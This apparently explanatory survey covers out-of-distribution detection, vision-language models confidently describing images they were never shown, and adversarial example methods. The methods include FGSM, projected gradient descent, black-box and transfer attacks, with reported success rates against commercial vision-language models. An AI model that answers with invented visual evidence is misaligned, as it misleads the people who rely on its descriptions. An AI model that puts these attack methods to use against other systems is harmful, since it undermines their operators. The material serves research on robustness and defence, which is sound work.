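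Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, tested 21 detectors of unfamiliar images on 56 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their training. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen familiar image scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Using the largest softmax probability as the score gave an AUROC of 90.7% when the network had labelled the familiar images correctly, but only 67.7% when it had mislabelled them. This score therefore depends in large part on how hard an image is to classify, rather than on whether it is unfamiliar. GRAM, a detector based on statistics of the internal features, had an AUROC of 89.7% in both cases. No detector was best for every network, and training methods that raised accuracy above the standard ResNet-50's 76.2% tended to make detection slightly worse.

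A network can also be trained to give every class the same probability on unfamiliar images. Hein and colleagues used noise for half of each training batch. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, this lowered the average confidence on new noise images from 0.83 to 0.10, the lowest possible value with ten classes, without increasing the test error. Confidence on photographs of house numbers fell from 0.80 to 0.33, but confidence on CIFAR-100, whose small photographs resemble those in CIFAR-10, stayed at 0.76. When the researchers adjusted the noise to raise confidence, the average rose to 0.99. Training on this adjusted noise lowered it to 0.11, but confidence on CIFAR-100 did not change.

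### Unfamiliar objects that resemble a known class

Images that resemble a known class remain the hardest for current detectors. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) built a test from 655 ImageNet validation images that belong to none of the 1,000 classes. One image, labeled "electric ray" in the original dataset, shows a freshwater fish called a Denison barb. More than half show a close relative of the labeled class, such as another breed or species.

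Researchers usually set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar images, then measure the share of unfamiliar images it also accepts. With EVA-02, the accurate ImageNet classifier from the relabelling studies, the best of 21 detectors on each test wrongly accepted 1.2% of a set of plant photographs, 16.9% of NINCO, an earlier test that its makers had checked for mislabelled images, and 65.0% of the new test. The lowest rate on the new test for any of the eight ImageNet classifiers was 64.4%. These figures somewhat understate the error, because the researchers chose the best detector for each test after seeing the results. But the new test is also harder than a random sample of unfamiliar objects would be, because people had already checked every image in it and accepted it as a member of a known class.

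With CLIP-style models, a detector can also compare each image with the names of classes outside the known set, and reject the image if these extra names match it better than the known ones. For the best such model, SigLIP 2, adding names from a general dictionary lowered the share of wrongly accepted images from 71.8% to 68.9%. Using a language model's suggestions for close relatives of each ImageNet class lowered it to 51.3%, and using the true names of the unfamiliar objects lowered it to 6.0%. The model's features can therefore separate most of these images from the known classes, but only with the right names, and developers rarely know in advance which unfamiliar objects will appear.

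### Vision-language models with nothing to look at

A vision-language model can reply that an image shows nothing recognisable, but often it doesn't. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about images without attaching the images. More than 60% of the time on average, models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 described visual details, such as car licence plates and medical diagnoses, without expressing doubt.

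In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models black images and real but unrelated ones. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5.4 answered about 97% of the questions without expressing uncertainty, and Claude Opus 4.8 about 76%. When the prompt also asked the models to classify the image as related, unrelated or blank, they wrongly accepted only about 24% and 15% of the images, respectively. Much of the failure therefore depends on whether the prompt asks the model to check the image. These rates combine black and unrelated images, so they don't show how often the models fail on black images alone.

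*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) traces the behaviour to training. If the question alone usually gives away the answer, a model that ignores the image has almost as low a loss as one that uses it. Ordinary training sets also contain no blank images, so the loss never penalises a confident answer to one. The researchers added blank and mismatched images to the training data, with replies that decline to answer. In tests of ten base models, the rate of unsupported answers fell from 45–88% to 3–18%, and the models no longer gave any for blank images. However, they sometimes declined to answer questions about valid images. One model did this between 3.5% and 25% of the time, depending on the random seed used in training.

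Newer models still invent evidence. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) reports a test of GPT-6 Astra with the images and videos removed. When asked whether a seated musician could reach out and touch the director, the model answered that the director was too far away. It scored 6.6% on the whole test without the images and videos and 53.6% with them, so it does rely on visual evidence when available.

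None of these four studies used random noise. The closest evidence comes from *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (2026), which tested eight networks that learn visual features without labels. When given white noise, the networks produced internal features with coherent spatial patterns that were not in the image. These networks don't name objects, though, so the result doesn't show how often a vision-language model would report an object in noise.

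## How a small change to the pixels changes the label

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that a tiny change to a photograph can change the label a network gives it, which most researchers at the time assumed would not happen. The team took images that a network labelled correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label of their choice. They succeeded with every image, on every network they studied. AlexNet labelled several altered photographs "ostrich", although the changes were hard to see. Over 64 examples, the typical change to a pixel value was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

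Random noise does far less damage than changes designed to fool a network. When Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a typical size of 1 to handwritten digits, the digits became hardly readable, yet the network still labelled 51% of them correctly. Changes designed for a particular network reduced its accuracy to zero with a typical size of only about 0.06.

In the best-known example, from Goodfellow and colleagues, GoogLeNet labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then raised or lowered every input value by 0.007, and the network labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The pattern of changes looks like coloured noise. GoogLeNet labelled the pattern alone "nematode" (a kind of worm), not "gibbon", with 8.2% confidence.

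KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* reports that the researchers changed the 32-bit numbers that enter the network. The change is too small to alter the 8-bit values of an ordinary image file, so saving the altered panda as such a file would erase the change. Most later experiments allow larger changes, which survive saving.

### Distances, budgets and threat models

To say how small a change is, a tester needs a measure of distance. Let δ be the list of changes to the pixel values. The two usual measures are

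L∞ distance: ‖δ‖∞ = maxᵢ |δᵢ|

L2 distance: ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σᵢ δᵢ²)

The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single value, and the L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance. Two changes with almost the same L2 distance can have very different L∞ distances. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of 1.74. Turning a single black pixel white gives 1.73, because it changes three values from 0 to 1. The L∞ distance is 0.03 in the first case and 1 in the second.

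The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest distance a test allows between the original image and the altered one. A budget means little unless the tester names the distance measure. An L∞ budget of 8/255 lets an attacker change every pixel value by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale, while an L2 budget of 8/255 allows almost no change to the image. Neither measure matches human vision well, since shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel hardly changes its appearance but can produce a large distance by both. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used the L∞ distance but called for measures closer to perceived similarity.

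The budget is one part of a threat model, a description of what the attacker knows, may change and wants to achieve. The attacker knows the network's weights in a white-box attack but not in a black-box attack, where they may or may not be able to submit images and see the answers. An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must cause a particular one. Targeted black-box attacks are especially difficult, because the change has to make networks that the attacker has never examined recognize the same wrong content (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026, *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*).

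Success rates depend heavily on these choices. An untargeted attack on an ImageNet classifier can succeed by changing the label from one dog breed to a similar one, while an attack that targets "ostrich" has to produce that exact label.

### Why many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues begin their explanation with a classifier that computes a single weighted sum. For a 32 × 32 colour image, let the score be

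s = w · x + b,

where x holds 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1, w holds a weight for each value, and b is a constant. A positive score means "cat" and a negative one "dog". The score is the lead of "cat" over "dog" in logits, so the confidence in "cat" is 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ).

Suppose that every weight is either 0.02 or −0.02 and that a photograph of a cat has a score of 1.5, which gives a confidence of 82%. An attacker with an L∞ budget of 8/255 can lower each value that has a positive weight by 8/255 and raise each value that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by only 0.0006, but all of them push in the same direction. Together they lower it by

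3,072 × 0.02 × 8/255 ≈ 1.93.

The score falls to about −0.43 and the confidence in "cat" to 39%, so the label becomes "dog".

Suppose the attacker chooses the direction of each change by tossing a coin. About half of the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. The score typically shifts by about 0.035 (√3,072 × 0.02 × 8/255), and the confidence stays close to 82%.

| Change to each value | Typical shift in score | New score | Confidence in "cat" |
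|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.5 | 82% |
| 8/255, random direction | 0.035 either way | 1.47 to 1.53 | 81% to 82% |
| 8/255, against the weights | −1.93 | −0.43 | 39% |

The aligned change is about 55 times (√3,072) as effective as the random one. With weights of equal size, this ratio depends only on the number of inputs. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for larger networks, it is about 388. In practice, the aligned change is slightly less effective than this because a pixel value that is already 0 or 1 can move in only one direction.

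Goodfellow and colleagues showed this effect in a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. An aligned change with an L∞ budget of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. That is a large budget, but people can still read the digits easily because the original images are almost entirely black and white. Deep networks are not linear, and researchers disagree about how much of their vulnerability this argument explains.

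### The fast gradient sign method

In a deep network, no single list of weights gives the right direction for each pixel value. An attacker can instead use the gradient of the loss. Training computes how the loss would change with each weight, and the same calculation can give the change with each pixel value. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, uses only the sign of each of these numbers:

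x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)).

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and L the loss. The attacker runs the image through the network once, computes the gradient once, and moves every pixel value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. The attacker then sets any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1.

For the linear classifier, this gives the same change worked out above. The gradient of the loss for "cat" is −(1 − 0.82) w, or about −0.18 w. A more confident classifier would have a smaller gradient, but the attack uses only the gradient's sign, so high confidence alone doesn't weaken it.

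*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) also gives a targeted form, where t is the label that the attacker wants:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, t)).

The minus sign lowers the loss for the wrong label instead of raising the loss for the correct one.

The method's weakness is that the gradient describes the network only near the starting image. In a ReLU network, the direction that raises the loss can change whenever a ReLU switches on or off. Suppose that a change *u*, measured as a fraction of the budget, gives "cat" a lead of

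0.5 − 2u + 4 · max(0, u − 0.5).

At the start, the lead is 0.5 and falls as *u* increases, so the fast gradient sign method jumps to *u* = 1. At *u* = 0.5, the lead is −0.5 and the label is "dog", but the ReLU switches on there and the lead rises back to 0.5 by *u* = 1. The method therefore ends at an image that is still labeled "cat".

*Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites a top-1 error rate on ImageNet of about 63% to 69% for this method as ε ranged from 2 to 32 steps. Making ε sixteen times as large changed the error rate little, which suggests that a single long step wastes much of the allowed change.

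### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. For an L∞ budget, it works as follows:

1. Start at a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient and move every value by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Return any value that has moved more than ε from its original to the nearest permitted value, and keep all values between 0 and 1.
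4. Repeat the second and third steps, often 20 times or more.

In symbols, the update is

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y))),

where Π is the projection, meaning the correction in the third step. Suppose that a pixel value is originally 120 on the scale from 0 to 255 and that the budget is eight steps, so it must stay between 112 and 128. If it starts at 125 and α is 2, it may move to 127 and then to 129, which the projection reduces to 128. In the example where the single long jump failed, steps of a quarter of the budget from the original image reach u = 0.5 after two moves and change the label.

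A tester usually repeats the procedure from several random starts and counts the network as wrong if any of them succeeds. For example, in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) used 20 steps of ε/4 and three starts on small images of clothing. Durgule also recorded the step at which each label first changed, which separated stronger networks from weaker ones more clearly than the rise in loss did. This measure gives no information about images that would fail only under a better attack.

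Mądry and colleagues tested whether the starting point matters. For each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, they ran the method from 100,000 random starts. The final images were about as far apart as random points within the budget, but their losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that other attacks using only gradients would rarely find images with much higher losses, but they acknowledged that there might be isolated ones that gradients don't lead to.

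A successful attack proves that the network misreads an image within the budget, but such an image may still exist when an attack fails. Defensive distillation, for example, had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness* (2016) then introduced three new attacks, each designed for a different measure of distance, that succeeded 100% of the time against networks with or without the defence. Testers now often combine several attacks, as in the AutoAttack suite.

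### Attacks that see only the output

Both gradient methods require the network's weights, which companies usually keep private. But an attacker can still learn something about the gradient from a service that returns scores. In the linear example, raising one pixel value by 0.1 changes the score by 0.1 times its weight, so dividing that change by 0.1 gives the weight. Testing all 3,072 values separately would take thousands of queries, and much of the research on such attacks is about using fewer.

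If the service returns only a label, an attacker learns only which side of a decision boundary each image is on. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists established methods for attacking both services that return scores and those that return only labels, so hiding the scores makes an attack harder but doesn't rule it out.

*Query-Efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples (superceded)* (2017) describes an early attack on a commercial product, Google's image-labelling service. The service returned scores that seemed to be neither probabilities nor logits, but the researchers still produced both an untargeted and a targeted adversarial example. They didn't count confusing a tabby cat with a Persian cat as a success in the untargeted attack. The perturbation budget was 0.1, more than three times 8/255. A few examples can't show how often the service would have failed.

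### Why adversarial examples transfer

An adversarial example made for one network can also be misclassified by another, which is called transfer. An attacker may therefore not need to query the target network.

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether images altered to fool one network also fool others. They split the MNIST training images into two halves, then trained two different networks on the first half and a third on the second. The table shows the share of test images each network got wrong after the researchers altered them to fool the first network, and the share it got wrong when they instead added random noise of about the same size.

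| Typical change | First network | Different design, same half | Same design, other half | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% | 2.2–2.6% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% | 2.6–2.8% |

The smallest changes that fooled the first network rarely fooled other networks, but enlarged versions fooled them much more often. With the enlarged changes, even a network trained on entirely different images misread 43% of the test images, about 16 times as many as with random noise.

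The linear example shows how this can happen. Suppose a second classifier has weights of the same size as the first, and 60% of them have the same sign. A change designed for the first classifier then pushes the second one's score in the intended direction at 60% of the values and in the opposite direction at 40%. The net shift is 20% of 1.93, or 0.39, which is 11 times the shift from random signs but too small to overturn a lead of 1.5. If 90% of the signs match, the shift is 1.54 and the label changes.

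Goodfellow and colleagues found that when a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misread an adversarial digit made to fool the deep network, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time.

Transfer still varies greatly between pairs of networks. *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026) tests images altered to make networks match them with the wrong captions. Images made for one version of CLIP succeeded 84% of the time on another version, but only 32% on ALBEF, a differently trained model. Images made for ALBEF succeeded 62% of the time on CLIP. A low rate for one pair therefore doesn't show that the target is safe from images made for other networks.

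### Commercial vision-language models in 2026

Transfer lets researchers test commercial models whose weights are secret. They make the altered images with public networks, show them to the commercial model and ask it for a description. The attacks below are all targeted, so they succeed only if the description matches a second, unrelated picture.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, tested a method called VISTA on 100 pairs of images. The version that never queried the commercial models while making the images succeeded on 93% of pairs with GPT-5, 81% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 64% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Because the test used only 100 pairs, the 95% interval for Claude is wide, from 54% to 73%.

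The L∞ budget was 16/255, twice that of the worked example. The researchers also reported a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 30.2 decibels, a measure of image quality that rises as the average squared change falls. A ratio of 30.2 decibels means a typical change of about eight steps out of 255. Changing every value by the full 16 steps would give 24.0 decibels. Changes of this size leave the original subject easy to recognise but may be visible as faint noise on smooth areas such as sky.

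A language model compared the description of the altered image with a description of the target picture and scored their similarity from 0 to 1. A score of 0.3 or more counted as success. Because that threshold may seem lenient, the researchers also asked three people to judge each description without seeing the automatic result. By majority vote, the success rates were 92%, 79% and 62%, almost the same as the automatic ones. But the descriptions often captured only part of the target. For GPT-5, 88% of descriptions mentioned or implied at least one of three keywords for the target picture, and only 19% covered all three.

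Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy found that a stricter threshold or a smaller budget considerably lowered the rates for a second version of VISTA, which does query the commercial model.

| L∞ budget | Similarity required | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 0.3 | 97% | 85% | 70% |
| 16/255 | 0.5 | 69% | 59% | 31% |
| 16/255 | 0.7 | 45% | 40% | 11% |
| 8/255 | 0.3 | 82% | 46% | 5% or less |
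| 4/255 | 0.3 | 26% | 11% | 1% |

VISTA's main advance was on Claude. An earlier method, M-Attack, had already reached 96% on GPT-5 and 81% on Gemini in the same test, but only 9% on Claude.

Newer models are also vulnerable. In *Beyond Random Starts*, Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026) used 1,000 pairs of ImageNet photographs, the same L∞ budget of 16/255 and a stricter similarity threshold of 0.5. Their strongest attack succeeded on 36.8% of the images with GPT-6.1 Sol, 50.7% with Gemini 4 Argon and 72.1% with Claude Opus 5.5. On photographs from ObjectNet, the rates fell to 17.3%, 36.1% and 49.6%. In a separate test on six open models, halving the budget to 8/255 cut the average success rate of a similar attack from 69.0% to 25.4%.

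Claude was the hardest of the three models to fool in the VISTA test and the easiest in this one. The two tests used different model versions, images, attacks and judges, so we can't tell from them whether Claude became more vulnerable or GPT less so. Results for the same attack also vary widely between papers. For M-Attack, Nie and colleagues measured a success rate of 29.1% on GPT-5.4 and 42.8% on Claude 4.6, while Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy measured 96% on GPT-5 and 9% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Nie and colleagues' own attack, which doesn't query the target models while making the images, averaged 77.1% on ten commercial models. A success rate therefore depends on the attack, model, images and judge, and a low one may only mean that the attack was weak.

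Letting a model reason longer before answering doesn't reliably protect it from attack. VISTA succeeded on 60% of images when Claude Sonnet 4.6 used its extended thinking mode and 64% when it didn't. With 100 images, that difference is well within the uncertainty. Nie and colleagues found that more reasoning sometimes made their attack more effective.

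## Why almost every image lies close to a wrong label

Attacks succeed on nearly every image, including photographs that are easy to classify. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-50 that labelled 94.1% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. After projected gradient descent altered the images within an L∞ limit of 8/255, the network labelled 0.7% correctly. Researchers still disagree about the cause, and their explanations draw on the arithmetic of networks, the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions, and the statistics of photographs.

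### Local linearity

Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation is that a network behaves almost like a single weighted sum near any given image, so thousands of tiny changes add up, as in the cat example of the previous section. The best theoretical support comes from Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*. They studied convolutional networks with random weights and two classes, where the sign of the output decides the label. They proved that three things hold with high probability:

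- The output for the image is no larger than some constant *a*, whether positive or negative.
- The gradient of the output at that image has a length of at least *C*.
- Within a distance of 2*a*/*C* of the image, the gradient changes by at most *C*/3.

The gradient's length therefore stays above 2*C*/3 throughout that neighbourhood. Following it downhill for a distance of 2*a*/*C* lowers the output by at least 4*a*/3. This is more than *a*, so a positive output becomes negative. For example, if *a* = 1.5 and *C* = 2, moving a distance of 1.5 lowers the output by at least 2.

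The full theorem is stronger: with a probability of at least 95%, one gradient step is enough to change the label, and the length of that step does not grow with the size of the image. The length of the image, treated as a list of numbers, grows with the square root of the number of pixel values, so the relative change is smaller for larger images. An earlier paper, *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025), proved that adversarial images exist within a longer distance of the original, but did not give a way to find them.

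The theorem covers untrained networks with a fixed number of layers and smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU. Trained networks are less linear. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out that linearity alone does not easily explain why attacks with many short steps work so much better than attacks with one long step. They also cite a rival account by Tanay and Griffin, in which the decision boundary tilts so that it passes close to the images along directions in which photographs vary little.

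### Geometry in thousands of dimensions

In a space with thousands of dimensions, a small region can lie close to almost every point. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied this with artificial data whose geometry they knew exactly. The points lay on two spheres in 500 dimensions, with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. The researchers trained a network on 50 million points to tell which sphere each point was on, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. But a gradient search restricted to the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from a random starting point. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

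Gilmer and colleagues proved that every classifier for these spheres has the same problem unless it is perfect. If it misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n,

where *n* is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹(0.99), for instance, is 2.33, the value that a standard normal variable stays below 99% of the time. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of 0.10. To double that distance, the error rate would have to fall to about 1 in 600,000.

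The bound holds because nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to its equator. The errors would be as far as possible from everything else if they formed a cap around one pole, but even a cap covering only 1% of the surface reaches almost to the equator.

A simpler network shows how a classifier can be almost perfectly accurate and still be vulnerable to attack. It computes a weighted sum of the squares of 500 rotated coordinates and calls a point "outer" if the sum exceeds 1. It classifies every point correctly only if every weight is between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, most of its weights were outside this range, but it made no errors on 20 million test points. At a typical point, the effects of weights that are too high and too low cancel out, like the coin-toss changes in the linear example. An attacker can cause an error by moving the point towards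 coordinates whose weights are all too high or all too low.

Handwritten digits fit this account less well. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of MNIST and lay at an average L2 distance of 6.59 from the images. For a real convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to an error was 1.3. So the geometry of digits would allow a classifier with a similar error rate whose errors are, on average, about five times as far from the images.

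#### From spheres to images

Pixel values between 0 and 1 fill a cube rather than a sphere. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, used a similar inequality for the cube. If a region holds a share *v* of the cube's volume, then the share of the cube within an L2 distance ε of that region is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(v) + √(2π) ε),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The table gives the distance within which at least 99% of the cube must lie.

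| Share of the cube in the region | Distance that reaches 99% of the cube |
|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.93 |
| 1/10 | 1.44 |
| 1/1,000 | 2.16 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 2.82 |

If a classifier labels one noise image in a thousand "ostrich", then almost every noise image is within a distance of 2.2 of an image it labels "ostrich". This distance is the same for images of every size, while two random 32 × 32 colour images are typically 22.6 apart.

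Photographs are not noise, so Shafahi and colleagues needed an assumption about how they are spread. Let *U* be the highest density of a class anywhere in the cube, where *U* = 1 means that the class is spread evenly over the whole cube. If the classifier gives that class no more than half of the cube, then a random image from the class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within ε, with a probability of at least

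1 − U e^(−πε²) / (2πε).

This is the corrected form of the bound from Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. With *U* = 1 and ε = 1, the probability is 99.3%. But if the class fills only a cube with sides half as long, *U* is 2^3072 in 3,072 dimensions, and the bound is uninformative until ε reaches about 26, more than the typical distance between two random images.

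Real classes do cluster this tightly. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured the smallest box, aligned with the main directions of variation, that contained all the images of a class. For photographs of vegetable seeds at 32 × 32 pixels, the average class's box had the same volume as a cube with sides of 0.45. At 96 × 96 pixels, the equivalent cube had sides of about 0.05. The exact sizes are doubtful because the calculation required many altered copies of each photograph, but the theorem would apply only if the classes were far more spread out. A robust classifier may therefore be possible if the classes are also well separated.

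#### What happens when images get larger

If high dimension were the main cause, larger images should be easier to attack. Shafahi and colleagues tested this by enlarging the MNIST digits, replacing every pixel with a block of identical pixels. Ordinary networks became much easier to fool. But they proved that enlarging the images does not make the best possible classifier more fragile, because the L2 distance needed to fool it doubles when the image's sides double. Networks trained on adversarial examples, a method called adversarial training, followed this rule closely. The extra fragility of the ordinary networks therefore came from how they were trained.

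The number of dimensions also does not explain why some datasets are harder to defend. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values and digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels have 3,136, yet networks trained on CIFAR-10 were far easier to attack, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of the CIFAR-10 images, which spreads each class more widely.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues ran a more realistic test by shrinking the same large images to four sizes. They trained 192 networks of four designs, with and without defences, on images of vegetable seeds, food, and pictures made by ten AI image generators. The table shows the size of change that fooled the most robust network on 90% of the images it had labelled correctly. The typical change is the root mean square of the changes to all pixel values, which range from 0 to 255.

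| Images | Typical change, 64 × 64 | Typical change, 400 × 400 | L2 distance, 64 × 64 | L2 distance, 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 6.6 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 4.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| AI-generated pictures | 2.2 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The larger images needed a smaller change at each pixel, although the total L2 distance rose because they have 39 times as many values. On the food images at 400 × 400 pixels, producing a particular wrong label required a change only about 1.6 times as large, on average, as producing any wrong label.

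Geometry doesn't force this result. A network could shrink a 256 × 256 image to 64 × 64 by averaging each 4 × 4 block, then classify the smaller image. The typical change needed to fool it would be at least as large as for the small-image network alone. The trained networks did worse. On food, the typical change fell from 4.5 steps at 64 × 64 to 2.4 at 256 × 256. One of the four designs, built on CLIP, resized every image to 224 × 224 before processing it, so its input size stayed the same. Without defences, the mean squared change needed to fool it on food still fell by a factor of 6.5 between the smallest and largest images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is geometry, the images or the networks.

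### Predictive patterns that people do not use

Neither account explains well why an image altered to fool one network so often fools another trained on different photographs. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that both networks have learned the same faint patterns, which really do predict the label.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* defines a feature as any number *f*(x) computed from an image. With two classes, labelled *y* = 1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if the average of *y* · *f*(x) is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker has changed every image, within the allowed limit, to make *y* · *f*(x) as low as possible. Useful features that fail this test are called non-robust.

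For example, suppose every cat photograph contains a fixed pattern, too faint for a person to see, that raises half of the 3,072 pixel values by 2/255 and lowers the other half by 2/255. Dog photographs contain the reverse. The values otherwise vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.25. A network can multiply each value by the sign of the cat pattern at that position and average the results. The sign of that average identifies the animal about 96% of the time. An attacker who can change each value by up to 8/255, which a person would also not see, can shift the expected average for a cat from 2/255 to −6/255, so its sign is wrong almost every time.

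#### Training on images with apparently wrong labels

To test whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues took the CIFAR-10 training images and chose a new class for each at random. They altered each image slightly until a standard network gave it the new class, then labelled it with that class. A person would see, for example, a cat labelled "ship". They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels. It got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% by guessing.

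In a harder version, the new label depended on the old one, so that all cat images might be relabeled "dog". The visible content then predicted the wrong label perfectly, and a network that relied on it would call ordinary cats "dog". Accuracy on ordinary photographs was still 43.7%. On a restricted version of ImageNet, accuracy was 87.9% in the first experiment and 64.4% in the harder one, compared with 96.6% after normal training. The small alterations must therefore have carried information about real ships and frogs.

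Ilyas and colleagues also linked these patterns to transfer. They trained five network designs on relabelled images made with a ResNet-50. The designs that learned more from these images were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples.

#### Replies

Gabriel Goh objected that the alterations might add a little visible evidence for the new label. He found that this leakage could explain a small amount of accuracy when the new labels were random. His objection is weaker for the harder version, where the visible content works against the correct answer.

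Preetum Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples contain no such patterns. His attack searches for changes that make one network mislabel an image while a group of similar networks still gives it the original label. Crawford and colleagues repeated both experiments on CIFAR-10 and measured accuracy on ordinary test images.

| Attack used to make the training images | New labels chosen at random | New labels chosen by a fixed rule |
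|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.0% | 33.4% |
| Designed not to transfer | 11.3% | 7.8% |

The new network learned almost nothing from images made with the second attack. The random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes used in training also returned about 86% of these images to their original label, compared with 4.5% of ordinary adversarial examples.

Crawford and colleagues then estimated how common each kind is. For every successful attack, they checked whether it also moved the average output of four other networks, trained in the same way from different random weights. If that average moved by less than a tenth of the usual difference between the two classes, they treated the attack as exploiting a quirk of one network. At a budget of 1/255, 64.3% of successful attacks met this definition, falling to 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255, the budget that most CIFAR-10 tests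 use. So nearly all successful attacks at that budget change something that the networks share. But networks of the same design might also share flaws unrelated to the photographs, and this measure would count those as shared features.

Results from sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that keeps the loss low even when the network's weights change slightly, are further evidence of two weaknesses. With this method, the share of quirks at 1/255 fell from 64.3% to 27.8%, but the average L∞ change needed to alter shared features stayed at 0.013. Adversarial training raised that average to 0.051.

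Ilyas and colleagues don't identify the patterns, and removing them from the data helps less than it should. They built a training set meant to contain only the features that an adversarially trained network uses, and ordinary training on it produced some robustness. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, a network trained this way got 42.2% of test images right under attack at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 61.6% at 8/255 for the adversarially trained network. The new network had apparently found fragile patterns even in the filtered images, so the vulnerability depends on the training method as well as the data.

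### Features that share directions

Another explanation involves how a network stores features. Each layer represents an image as a list of numbers, and a feature such as "has wings" corresponds to a direction in the space of such lists. If a layer has more features than numbers, the directions cannot all be perpendicular, so changing one feature slightly changes the readings of others. Interpretability researchers call this superposition.

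Suppose 100 other features each overlap with "has wings" by 0.1, so a change of 1 in any of them shifts the "wings" reading by 0.1. An attacker who changes each of them by 0.1 in the right direction shifts the reading by 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, without adding anything that looks like a wing. In ordinary images these small shifts mostly cancel, because the features vary in different directions.

The arithmetic of the linear example also applies inside the network, so overlapping features could explain the fragile directions. But in the relabelling experiment, a new network learned about real ships from another network's adversarial examples, which wouldn't happen if the overlaps were accidents of one network. The explanation therefore works only if features overlap in similar ways in different networks, perhaps because the networks learn from similar photographs.

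### The set of images that a network is confident about

Salvatore and colleagues start from the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a class, which they call the perceptual manifold of that class. For "cat", it contains every possible image to which the network assigns a "cat" probability above 0.9. This includes photographs of cats, but also noise images like the fooling images described earlier.

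To sample the set, the researchers started from an image of uniform random noise. At each step, they changed the pixels in the direction that raised the log probability of "cat", then clipped the pixel values to between 0 and 1. They stopped when the probability of "cat" passed 0.9, and repeated this from new noise to collect up to a million samples.

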